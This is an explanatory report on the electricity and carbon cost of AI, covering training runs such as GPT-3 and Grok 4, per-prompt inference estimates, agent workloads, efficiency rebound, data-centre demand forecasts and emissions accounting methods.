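In a 2021 technical report, David Patterson's team at Google worked out how much energy it took to train GPT-3. Training needed 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, and each Nvidia V100 chip performed 24.6 trillion a second, about a fifth of its peak. That comes to 3.5 million chip-hours. Each chip and its share of the server drew 330 watts, and the data centre's PUE was 1.1, which gives a total of 1,287 megawatt-hours.

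Two years earlier, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum had estimated that training BERT, a leading language model of the time, took about 1.5 megawatt-hours. Their paper became famous for estimating that developing a model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. That figure covered an automated search through many model designs, not a single training run. Patterson's team later calculated that the figure was 88 times too high, because the search had used smaller models and more efficient hardware than Strubell's team had assumed.

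The largest of these estimates is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI starts from 246 million hours on H100 chips. Each chip can draw 0.7 kilowatts and averages about three-quarters of that during training. The other computing equipment multiplies the total by 2.03, and the building's overheads multiply it by 1.2:

246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 GWh

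Epoch AI's result is 310 GWh, about 240 times the total for GPT-3. The least certain input is the number of chip-hours, which rests on xAI's often vague public statements about how much it had scaled up from Grok 3. The multiplier for other equipment matters less, since using the 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3 would give 270 GWh.

Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the Grok 4 run to all the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including fuel for cars and heating. An average US household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Epoch AI, so the run's 310 GWh would supply about 29,500 homes for a year.

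For more recent models, Ostrovsky gives only a typical number of calculations, around 10<sup>26</sup>. On H100 chips running at 35% of peak, with the same power and overheads as Grok 4, a training run of that size would take about 80 million chip-hours and 100 GWh. At 20% of peak, it would take 180 GWh. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same calculations, but some developers have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model.

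### What the figures for one request include

Google has published the only detailed measurement from a large commercial chatbot. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power of the machines serving Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. Accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of that, CPUs and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. The figure excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

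To calculate this unusual median, the Google team averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few prompts with long outputs, or on lightly used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The 0.24 Wh figure is therefore fair for a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably underestimate Gemini's total.

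Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain what that figure covers or how OpenAI calculated it.

Microsoft researchers reached a similar result by simulation. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modelled open models with more than 200 billion parameters on servers with eight or ten H100s. Their method amounts to this:

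energy per request = PUE × server power × tokens in the reply / tokens the server generates per second

For example, suppose a server draws 7 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token reply takes about 0.3 watt-hours. The researchers ran 10,000 random combinations of reply length, power and PUE, and got a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with half the results between 0.16 and 0.60. The IEA quotes the study's median as 0.34.

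The median of 0.31 watt-hours per request is for servers assumed to be fully busy. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and estimate that a service handling a billion requests a day would use 0.73 GWh daily. That averages 0.73 watt-hours per request, more than twice the median, mostly because long replies pull up the average.

Ostrovsky (2026) put the energy used by a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. He does not say how large that share is. In 2025, Epoch AI put a ChatGPT query at 0.3 watt-hours, excluding development. Development may not account for the whole difference, since the models and the replies may also have changed.

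These figures are close together, but published estimates as a whole are more spread out. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates and records which parts of the system each one covers. It then adjusts them to a common boundary of servers plus building overheads, multiplying accelerator-only estimates by 1.72 and server-only estimates by 1.13.

After this adjustment, the 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer still ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of about 100. The lowest was for a model with eight billion parameters, and the highest was a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. When Bahi kept only the five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a similar large commercial service, the range narrowed to 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours, a factor of 1.8.

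Differences in boundaries therefore explain a factor of about two, and most of the spread comes from the model and how it is run. Google's data support this. Counting only accelerators, and only in its most efficient data centres, gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. Multiplying by 1.72 raises that to 0.17, and most of the remaining gap to 0.24 comes from how busy the machines were. Bahi's collection is weakened, though, by its reliance on a single modelling study for 91 of its 134 estimates.

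### Why some requests use much more

Batching, which means processing several users' requests together, can reduce the energy used per request because the chip reads the model's parameters once at each step and uses them for the whole batch. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU energy of 46 models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Larger batches also make each user's reply arrive more slowly.

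Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server with two GPUs. When they raised the traffic from one request a second to 16, the server's power rose by 16% while its output nearly quadrupled, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. Laboratory tests that handle one request at a time can therefore be very misleading. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that tests and estimates without optimisations such as handling requests together overstate the energy per request by a factor of 4 to 20.

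Longer replies use more energy because the model makes another pass for each token. They also limit batch size, since the chip has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token so far. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B wrote 627 tokens on average in ordinary conversation and 7,035 when it reasoned through problems. The largest batch that fitted in memory fell from 512 requests to 128, and the energy per token doubled. Together, these effects raised the energy per reply from 95 joules (0.03 watt-hours) to 2,192 joules (0.6 watt-hours).

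Luo and colleagues ran maths problems one at a time, without batching, and found that turning on reasoning changed the energy per token by less than 1%. Total energy rose only because the model wrote 21% to 75% more tokens.

The difference is much larger for some models. The IEA lists 0.05 watt-hours for a "medium" language model and 7.6 for a "reasoning" one, but both figures are for the same DeepSeek model, with reasoning off and on. Fortune (2025) reports the results of the underlying study as 50 and 7,626 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts. Across the 40 models in that study, reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average. The IEA includes only GPU electricity, and the tests did not imitate an efficient commercial service, so neither number is a good estimate of what a company's chatbot uses.

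Larger models generally use more energy per token, but many recent ones use only some of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters, of which three billion were active at a time, used less than a third of the energy per token of a 32-billion-parameter model that used all of its parameters. Inactive parameters still take up memory, so a 235-billion-parameter model with 22 billion active needed more GPUs than the 32-billion-parameter model and therefore used more energy.

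For video, resolution and the number of frames can affect energy use more than the size of the model. Generating one clip in the same tests took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (about 7 to 320 watt-hours). A model with five billion parameters used more energy than one with 14 billion, largely because its video had a higher resolution.

Bahi's central estimates give a sense of how much the task matters:

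| Task | Watt-hours | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a piece of text | 0.0023 | 0.0011–0.0034 |
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Generating an image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a document of about 10,000 tokens | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Generating a short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day of using coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

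### Agents

The agent figures in the table are the least certain. They come from Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who multiplied the token counts in their own usage records by estimates of the energy per token. An agent calls the model many times, and each call includes the record of what the agent has done so far. The operator can cache much of the earlier processing, but reading it back still takes energy, and no provider has disclosed how much.

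Couch assumes 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens of output, 390 per million tokens of new input and 39 per million tokens read from the cache. Suppose a task involves 20,000 tokens of output, 200,000 of new input and two million from the cache:

(0.02 × 1,950) + (0.2 × 390) + (2 × 39) = 195 watt-hours

The output accounts for only a fifth of this energy. Hausfather tested assumptions that cached input takes from 1% to 25% as much energy as new input, which gave estimates of 125 to 312 watt-hours for the same task.

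Luo and colleagues measured the energy an agent used on 50 software-repair tasks, run one at a time on their two-GPU server. Each task took about 830 watt-hours (2,989 kilojoules). The energy per output token was 63 times as high as when the server was busy with ordinary chat requests. The agent had the server to itself, so there was no batching, and the GPUs still drew about 150 watts while the agent ran tests or searched files. A commercial operator would use the GPUs for other users' requests during that time, so 830 watt-hours is probably too high for a commercial service running the same model. However, the model had only 27 billion parameters, and many commercial agents use larger ones.

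GPU readings alone would have missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy use in these experiments. The IEA's estimate of 50 watt-hours for an agent with reasoning is based only on GPU readings, and it covers a fairly short task with four to six calls to the model.

More elaborate agents tend to use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared ways of doing software tasks on different hardware. The version without an agent used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the version with several agents used the least in none.

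Using less energy per token doesn't always reduce the energy an agent needs to complete a task. Quantisation, a common way to save energy, stores a model's parameters with less precision. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that 4-bit precision generally used less energy per token, but the agent sometimes needed so many more tokens that it used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task.

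### How many requests equal one training run?

Suppose a final training run uses 300 GWh and each request uses 0.3 watt-hours:

300 billion watt-hours / 0.3 watt-hours = 1 trillion requests

At 2.5 billion requests a day, ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, answering requests would take 400 days to use as much electricity as the training run. At the 0.73 watt-hours per request that Oviedo and colleagues' total implies, it would take 164 days. Two billion agent tasks at 150 watt-hours each would use the same amount. Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours can't be used here because it already includes some development energy.

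The earlier comparison also found that a trillion replies take as many calculations as a training run, but that run took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and would use only about 100 GWh on the assumptions above. At 0.3 watt-hours each, about 330 billion replies would use the same amount of electricity. On these rough figures, serving uses about three times as much electricity per calculation as training does.

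A company may replace its model before it reaches the break-even point, and its traffic is usually split between several models. Break-even also comes much later if all research computing is included. If research used ten times as much electricity as the final run, answering requests at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would take 4,000 days to use as much. The tenfold figure comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024 and is probably too high for electricity.

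### Where the rest of the electricity goes

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes the numbers given to consumers for each request as reassuringly small and apparently at odds with AI's overall demand. The ten billion requests a day in the IEA's example would use only 3.65 TWh a year, or 0.75% of the electricity used by all data centres in 2025.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion requests a day would use 1.7 GWh a day instead of 0.7 GWh if 10% of them needed long answers with more reasoning. At that rate, ten billion requests a day would use about 6.2 TWh a year, still only 4% of the electricity used at AI-focused sites.

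If serving took 45% to 65% of the electricity at AI-focused sites, research and training took the other 54 to 85 TWh. Final runs of leading models used very little of that, since even 54 TWh would be enough for about 170 runs the size of Grok 4. Most of it must have gone to experiments, unreleased models and the many smaller models that other companies train.

That leaves 70 to 101 TWh for serving, and idle machines can account for only part of it. Under the Berkeley laboratory's assumptions, a server at 20% utilisation uses about twice as much electricity per unit of work as one that is always busy. Doubling the IEA's 3.65 TWh to allow for this gives less than 8 TWh. Google's measurement suggests a smaller effect, since idle machines accounted for only 10% of the energy per prompt.

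Agents probably used more energy than chat by the end of 2025, but not enough to account for the gap. If ten million developers each used 2,150 watt-hours a day on 250 working days, they would use 5.4 TWh a year. Reaching 70 TWh would take about 1.3 billion agent tasks a day at 150 watt-hours each. Agents' energy use could still grow substantially. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would draw an average of 63 gigawatts, about as much as all data centres are expected to draw in 2026.

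Video would need similarly high volumes to explain the gap. At 124 watt-hours a clip, people would have to generate about 220 million clips a day to use 10 TWh a year. Images are even less likely to explain it, because using the same amount of energy would take 23 billion images a day.

Recommendation and advertising systems are a stronger candidate. Meta's Superintelligence Labs had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Meta used as many for recommendations and advertising, and each needed as much power capacity as OpenAI's do, they would use 9.5 TWh a year at full power. The real figure could be half that, but Google, Amazon, ByteDance and others run similar systems. A single recommendation uses very little energy, but if it took as much as classifying a piece of text, every trillion recommendations a day would add 0.8 TWh a year.

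Business use is probably large too, though it overlaps with the other explanations. Google Cloud accounted for about half of Alphabet's machine-learning computing in 2025, and its customers train models, run agents and process documents in bulk. Little of this appears in public counts of chatbot messages.

Token counts also suggest that chat is a small part of the traffic. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring inference by its energy use, cites a report that China was processing about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. Ten billion chatbot requests, each with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output, would come to only 8 trillion. At 0.5 to 3.5 joules per token, China's traffic would use 7 to 50 TWh a year. The lower end is more likely because many of the tokens are probably input, which takes less energy than output.

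Research and training probably account for between a third and just over half of the gap in 2025. Recommendation systems and business customers are the most likely explanation for most of the rest, but nobody has published industry-wide measurements of either. Agents may already account for a much larger share in 2026.

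## How fast will the load grow, and will efficiency slow it?

The electricity that goes into serving language models is the product of four numbers:

total energy = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

Better efficiency lowers only the last of them. Suppose a billion people each give a chatbot three tasks a day, the average task takes 500 tokens, and each token takes 0.001 watt-hours:

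1 billion × 3 × 500 × 0.001 watt-hours = 1.5 GWh a day

A few years later, the energy per token has fallen tenfold. But there are now 1.5 billion users, each of them gives the software six tasks a day, and the average task takes 4,000 tokens:

1.5 billion × 6 × 4,000 × 0.0001 watt-hours = 3.6 GWh a day

The total is 2.4 times as high, although each token takes a tenth of the energy. The average task can grow this much even if most people keep using chatbots as before. If 95% of tasks still take 500 tokens and the other 5% are agent tasks of 70,000 tokens, the average is about 4,000 tokens, and the agent tasks use almost 90% of the electricity.

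### How fast efficiency is improving

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. In the best-known example, Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, so it must have used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier.

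That rate can't last, because two more years of it would cut the energy used per prompt to about 0.0002 watt-hours, a tenth of what Bahi estimates for just classifying a piece of text. Google's median also depends on which model handles the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model would lower it even if no model became more efficient.

Chips improve much more slowly. By the usual estimate, they do 30% to 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. Epoch AI uses a figure in that range for OpenAI, which tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt therefore did about a third more computing each year. An earlier Epoch AI dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers implies about 25%, because the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while their power needs doubled. At 30% to 40%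 a year, chips alone would take seven to nine years to become ten times as efficient.

Most of the rapid improvement must therefore come from better software and from smaller models that match older, larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Prices are an imperfect guide to energy use, since they also fall when competition cuts profit margins. The finding also applies to a fixed level of ability, while customers tend to move to better models. The paper notes that much of the recent progress on such tests has required more expensive models.

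### How fast use is growing

The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled over a year. If both figures describe the same services, each user accounted for roughly three times as many tokens as before, though Google's count includes search summaries that users did not request.

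Agents also need more computing for each token they generate, because the model has to process a much longer record of earlier work. Epoch AI modelled how fast the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run a large open model, Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a typical ratio for general use, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. The rate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for a coding agent, and to 500 million with 128,000, which long coding sessions easily reach. If the chips draw similar power in each case, a token at the end of a long agent session takes about 40 times as much electricity as one in an ordinary chat.

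In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li calculated this from chip sales and performance, so it shows how much agent work the machines could do, not how much they did. The capacity to run agents grew faster because agents depend heavily on memory and the links between chips, and newer chips have improved in both as well as in raw speed.

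The finding is therefore partly good news for electricity use. If each watt does a third more computing than a year before, a fleet with 2.6 times the computing capacity needs about twice the power:

2.6 / 1.33 ≈ 2

By that rough calculation, the new fleet could do 4.6 times as much agent work for twice the electricity. Each unit of work would take less than half the energy, but total electricity use would still double if companies used all the new capacity.

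Electricity use has grown far more slowly than token counts. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the electricity used for serving grew at the same rate while token counts grew tenfold, average energy per token fell by a factor of almost seven (10 / 1.5). Efficiency has clearly reduced the electricity needed for today's traffic, but much of that traffic would not exist if tokens still cost what they did a year earlier.

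### Does efficiency cause the growth?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call the extra use caused by better efficiency the rebound effect. A 20% rebound cancels a fifth of the expected saving, and a rebound above 100% raises total consumption.

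The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure this with an elasticity, and if it stays constant:

growth in use = (fall in price)<sup>elasticity</sup>

Suppose the energy and the price of a token both fall tenfold, so that without any extra use the electricity saving would be 90%:

| Elasticity | Use | Total electricity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 68% lower | 24% |
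| 1.0 | 10 times as high | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | 16 times as high | 58% higher | 165% |

Sam Altman has argued that the rebound will be large. In a February 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". He cited a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI, however, puts the drop from GPT-4's price to GPT-4o's launch price at only four- to sixfold. As head of OpenAI, Altman also needs investors to believe that demand will keep growing.

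Recent trends seem to support him. If use grows tenfold a year while prices fall by a factor of five to ten, the elasticity is between 1.0 and 1.4, enough for a rebound of 100% or more. But this calculation assumes that falling prices caused the whole increase. Over the same period, models also became able to do new kinds of work, more people learned how to use them, and companies built them into products people already had.

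Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. Price probably matters much less to them than to other users. No estimate shows prices halving every month, so most of this growth must have a cause other than falling prices, probably that the agents became more useful.

Rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency. It is likely to be small when cooling and hardware use less electricity, and could be large when software gets faster. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, draws 2 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment, and runs on electricity that costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity costs 16 cents an hour, or 8% of the rent. Halving electricity use through better cooling and more efficient hardware would cut the cost of a token by only 4%, which few customers would notice. Software that doubles the number of tokens the chip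 produces in an hour would cut it by 50%.

To separate rebound from growth that would have happened anyway, researchers would need to see prices change while the models stayed the same. If a company cut the price of one model and its use rose faster than that of similar models, the price cut would be the likely reason, provided customers hadn't just switched from the company's other models. Companies could test this directly by offering lower prices or higher usage limits to randomly chosen customers. Growth with other causes would continue where prices and limits had not changed, and would jump when a better model came out at the same price. The companies would also have to publish each model's energy use per token. They already have most of these data but have not released them.

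Computing is currently in short supply, so the size of the rebound matters less. When customers are waiting, a company that doubles the speed of its software can serve twice as many customers on the same machines, and its electricity use hardly changes. Total consumption then depends mainly on how many machines companies can install. Efficiency would reduce it only if companies bought fewer machines, and they have little reason to do so while they can sell everything those machines produce.

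Cheaper AI could also raise energy use outside data centres by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this could add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% if companies adopted them widely. The two effects could roughly cancel out, but the savings depend on companies overcoming barriers such as a lack of digital skills.

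### What forecasters expect

The IEA and the Berkeley laboratory start their forecasts with expected shipments of servers and chips, while EPRI starts with construction projects, as does BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, in its main US forecast. BloombergNEF's global forecast, in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), is the highest in the table below, at about 7% of the world's electricity in 2035.

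| Source | Area and year | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | World, 2030 | 950 TWh | – |
| IEA, 2025 | World, 2035 | about 1,200 TWh | 700 to over 1,700 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | World, 2035 | 2,354 TWh | – |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US, 2030 | 649 TWh | 521–843 TWh |
| EPRI, 2026 | US, 2030 | – | about 390–800 TWh |

The IEA's range for 2035 comes from four cases in its 2025 report. Demand reaches about 1,200 TWh in the base case. It passes 1,700 TWh in the "Lift-Off" case, where AI spreads faster and companies overcome supply problems. In the "High Efficiency" case, better hardware and software hold it to about 970 TWh for the same amount of computing. In "Headwinds", weak adoption and supply bottlenecks hold it to about 700 TWh. BloombergNEF's forecast is more than a third above the highest of these cases. Efficiency saves about 230 TWh, or a fifth of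 the base case, while Lift-Off and Headwinds differ by about 1,000 TWh, so the IEA appears to consider adoption and supply much less certain than efficiency.

The IEA and Berkeley figures for 2030 are also hard to reconcile. Data centres outside the United States used about 261 TWh in 2025. If US data centres use 649 TWh in 2030 and the world total is 950 TWh, the rest of the world would use 301 TWh, only 15% more than in 2025. If consumption outside the United States doubled, as the IEA expects for the world as a whole, the world total would be about 1,170 TWh.

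Smith and colleagues project that US data-centre electricity use in 2030 will be 51% higher than the roughly 430 TWh projected in the IEA's 2025 report. The two organisations use almost the same method, and much of the difference comes from their shipment forecasts. Smith and colleagues call the gap a sign of how sensitive such projections are to assumptions about future shipments.

They also changed their assumptions a few at a time to see how much each mattered:

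| Change to the central projection | Result for 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| 15% more ASICs shipped | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Inference utilisation and AI servers' idle power both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All the lowest values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All the highest values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

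Raising both utilisation and idle power has the largest effect of any single scenario. It increases the average power of AI servers by 28%, which adds 133 TWh including the buildings' overheads. By the laboratory's formula, higher idle power alone would increase average power by about 19%, and higher utilisation alone by about 11%.

Higher idle power uses extra electricity for no extra work, while busier servers do more computing. Smith and colleagues keep the number of servers the same in both cases, but an operator that could keep its servers busier might buy fewer. The 20.6% is therefore a good measure of how much the laboratory's ignorance about inference servers matters, but a weaker guide to what would happen if operators ran them better.

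BloombergNEF forecasts 118 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2030, according to Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*. This is harder to compare with the Berkeley laboratory's 649 TWh because it is in gigawatts. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use 1,034 TWh. It would match the laboratory's figure if it ran at 63% of full power on average. At the 48% that the IEA estimates for the world's data centres, it would use 496 TWh, which is below the bottom of the laboratory's range.

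### How past forecasts turned out

In 2016, the Berkeley laboratory expected US data centres' electricity use to stay almost flat, rising from about 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. For years, more efficient servers and the move to larger sites had offset the growth in computing. Soon afterwards, servers with accelerators began to raise the total, and the laboratory's 2024 report estimates that consumption had reached 76 TWh by 2018. The 2016 forecast was wrong because of these new servers, whose effect no one could have foreseen from the data available at the time.

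The IEA's projection, by contrast, was too high. In January 2024, it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800. Gartner now expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, and mining probably adds 150 to 200, for a total of 715 to 765. That is somewhat below the IEA's central figure and far below the top of its range.

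More recent short-term forecasts have done better. The IEA reports that the 17% growth in 2025 matched its projections. The Berkeley laboratory's new forecast for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range it published in 2024, even though Smith and colleagues had to revise many of their inputs. This suggests consistency, but a newer forecast by the same team can't test whether the older one was accurate.

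BloombergNEF has revised its forecasts much more. In April 2025, it expected US data centres to need 78 gigawatts in 2035. By December, it had raised that to 106 gigawatts (Marshall, 2025, *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*), which was still lower than forecasts from Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey (Axios, 2025, *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows*). In July 2026, it raised the forecast again, by 83%, to 194 gigawatts, about two and a half times the April 2025 figure.

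The news site Latitude Media attributes the latest increase to developers adding projects to the pipeline. BloombergNEF estimates how many of them will open by applying past completion rates, which Mark Daly, a co-author of the forecast, admitted could be "too generous". Most of the new projects come from first-time developers, and builders now face more competition for workers and equipment. A forecast made this way rises whenever developers announce more projects, including some they will never build.

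Judging by this record, forecasts two or three years ahead are reasonably useful. Forecasts for 2035 are closer to scenarios, and BloombergNEF's figure of 2,354 TWh is best read as an estimate of what could happen if recent plans go ahead.

### Chips, memory and turbines

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If chips do a third more computing per watt each year, each year's new chips need about 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's.

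Annual electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by about 52 TWh in 2025. If that increase kept growing 1.9-fold each year, these sites would add roughly 98 TWh in 2026 and 185 TWh in 2027, bringing their total to nearly 440 TWh. The IEA expects their consumption to triple to about 465 TWh, but not until 2030. Its forecast can therefore hold only if growth in chip sales slows within a year or two, or if many chips sit unused until there is somewhere to run them.

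The IEA gives reasons to expect growth to slow. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need, became scarce over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. It says that such bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could push demand above its central projection after 2030.

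Analysts disagree about whether chip supply is the limit. Analysts at IDC told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, was holding back the market. BloombergNEF found more than enough chip production to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. Both could be right if factories make fewer chips than customers want but more than developers can find powered buildings for. BloombergNEF's second US forecast, which starts from expected chip sales instead of building projects, supports this explanation. It reaches 207 gigawatts by 2033, more than the main forecast expects in 2035.

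Power supply is the next constraint. Long waits for grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired power stations, but turbines are also scarce. Orders for them rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover failures and swings in load. The agency estimates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

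Most of the planned gas capacity may not start operating soon. BloombergNEF has counted 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas capacity in the United States, but only a small share of it is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity to power data centres worldwide by 2030.

Data centres can sometimes use more electricity even when few new power stations are built, because existing ones can run for more hours. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) modelled demand growing 30% faster through 2030 than the firm had previously assumed. In the model, supply-chain delays and slow permits kept most new generation from opening in time, so existing gas and coal plants met the extra demand. Turbine shortages could therefore affect the source of the electricity more than the amount, at least where the grid has spare capacity.

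### Finance and the market falls of 2026

Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected a 75% rise in 2026, to over $700 billion. The companies cannot fund all of this themselves, so growth increasingly depends on lenders and investors. The IEA warns that data centres' electricity use has become sensitive to market sentiment and to what investors expect AI to earn.

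In early November 2026, the Nasdaq 100, a US share index dominated by large technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centres, according to a headline by Linford (2026) in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

Companies have good reason to keep their existing servers busy even when share prices fall, because they have already paid for the machines and electricity is a small part of the cost of running them. They will usually complete half-finished buildings too. If the falls reduce spending, new developers that depend on borrowing will probably cut back first, and this would affect electricity use mostly from 2028 onwards. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much more of their construction from profits, so their investment plans for 2027 will be a better sign of future demand than share prices.

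## How much carbon dioxide follows from this electricity use?

Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The figure includes work unrelated to machine learning but excludes backup generators. In its 2026 report, the IEA projects that these emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

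These estimates come from multiplying electricity use by carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour. The IEA's 180 million tonnes works out at about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. If data centres use about 1,200 TWh in 2035, as in the agency's base case, 350 million tonnes would work out at about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour. Electricity use would nearly triple, but emissions would only about double because grids would be cleaner.

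*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, by the insurer Allianz, gives a higher total of 286 million tonnes for 2025. It attributes 218 million tonnes to electricity and 66 million to manufacturing hardware and constructing buildings, which the IEA does not count. Those 66 million tonnes account for most of the gap between the two estimates, and a year's growth explains some of the rest.

To estimate emissions from machine learning alone, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*) matched individual AI sites to their local grids. They estimate that these sites used 57 TWh in 2024 and caused 20.4 million tonnes of emissions, including small amounts of other greenhouse gases. They expect 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies. Their inventory includes only sites with public evidence of AI use or suitable equipment, and covers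 little more than half of the electricity that the IEA attributes to AI-focused sites. Applying their average of 357 grams per kilowatt-hour to the IEA's 155 TWh gives about 55 million tonnes for 2025.

BloombergNEF's November 2026 forecast for 2035 is much higher, at 2,354 TWh, which would mean about 690 million tonnes at the IEA's 290 grams per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF also calculates that the gas plants that developers have announced at US data centres would emit 345 million tonnes a year if all were built. That is almost as much as the IEA projects for all data centres worldwide in 2035.

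### One site, four answers

The emissions attributed to a single data centre depend heavily on the accounting method. Suppose a US site draws a constant 100 megawatts, so it uses 876 GWh a year, and has a contract to buy the same amount each year from a solar farm on the same grid.

The location-based method multiplies the site's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method, as Computing's *Built at any cost* explains, bases the figure on the electricity the company has bought under contract, so the solar purchase brings the total to zero. Hourly matching counts solar power only in the hours when the site could use it. The farm produces too much at noon and nothing at night, so suppose this covers 45% of the site's consumption.

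The marginal method asks which power station generates more because the site is there. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, give figures equivalent to about 401 grams per kilowatt-hour for gas and 948 for coal, including leaked methane. With a grid average of 370 grams, roughly the US figure for 2023, the results are:

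| Method | Calculation | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid average (location-based) | 876 GWh × 370 g | 324,000 |
| Contracts over the year (market-based) | (876 − 876) GWh × 370 g | 0 |
| Contracts matched by the hour | 482 GWh × 370 g | 178,000 |
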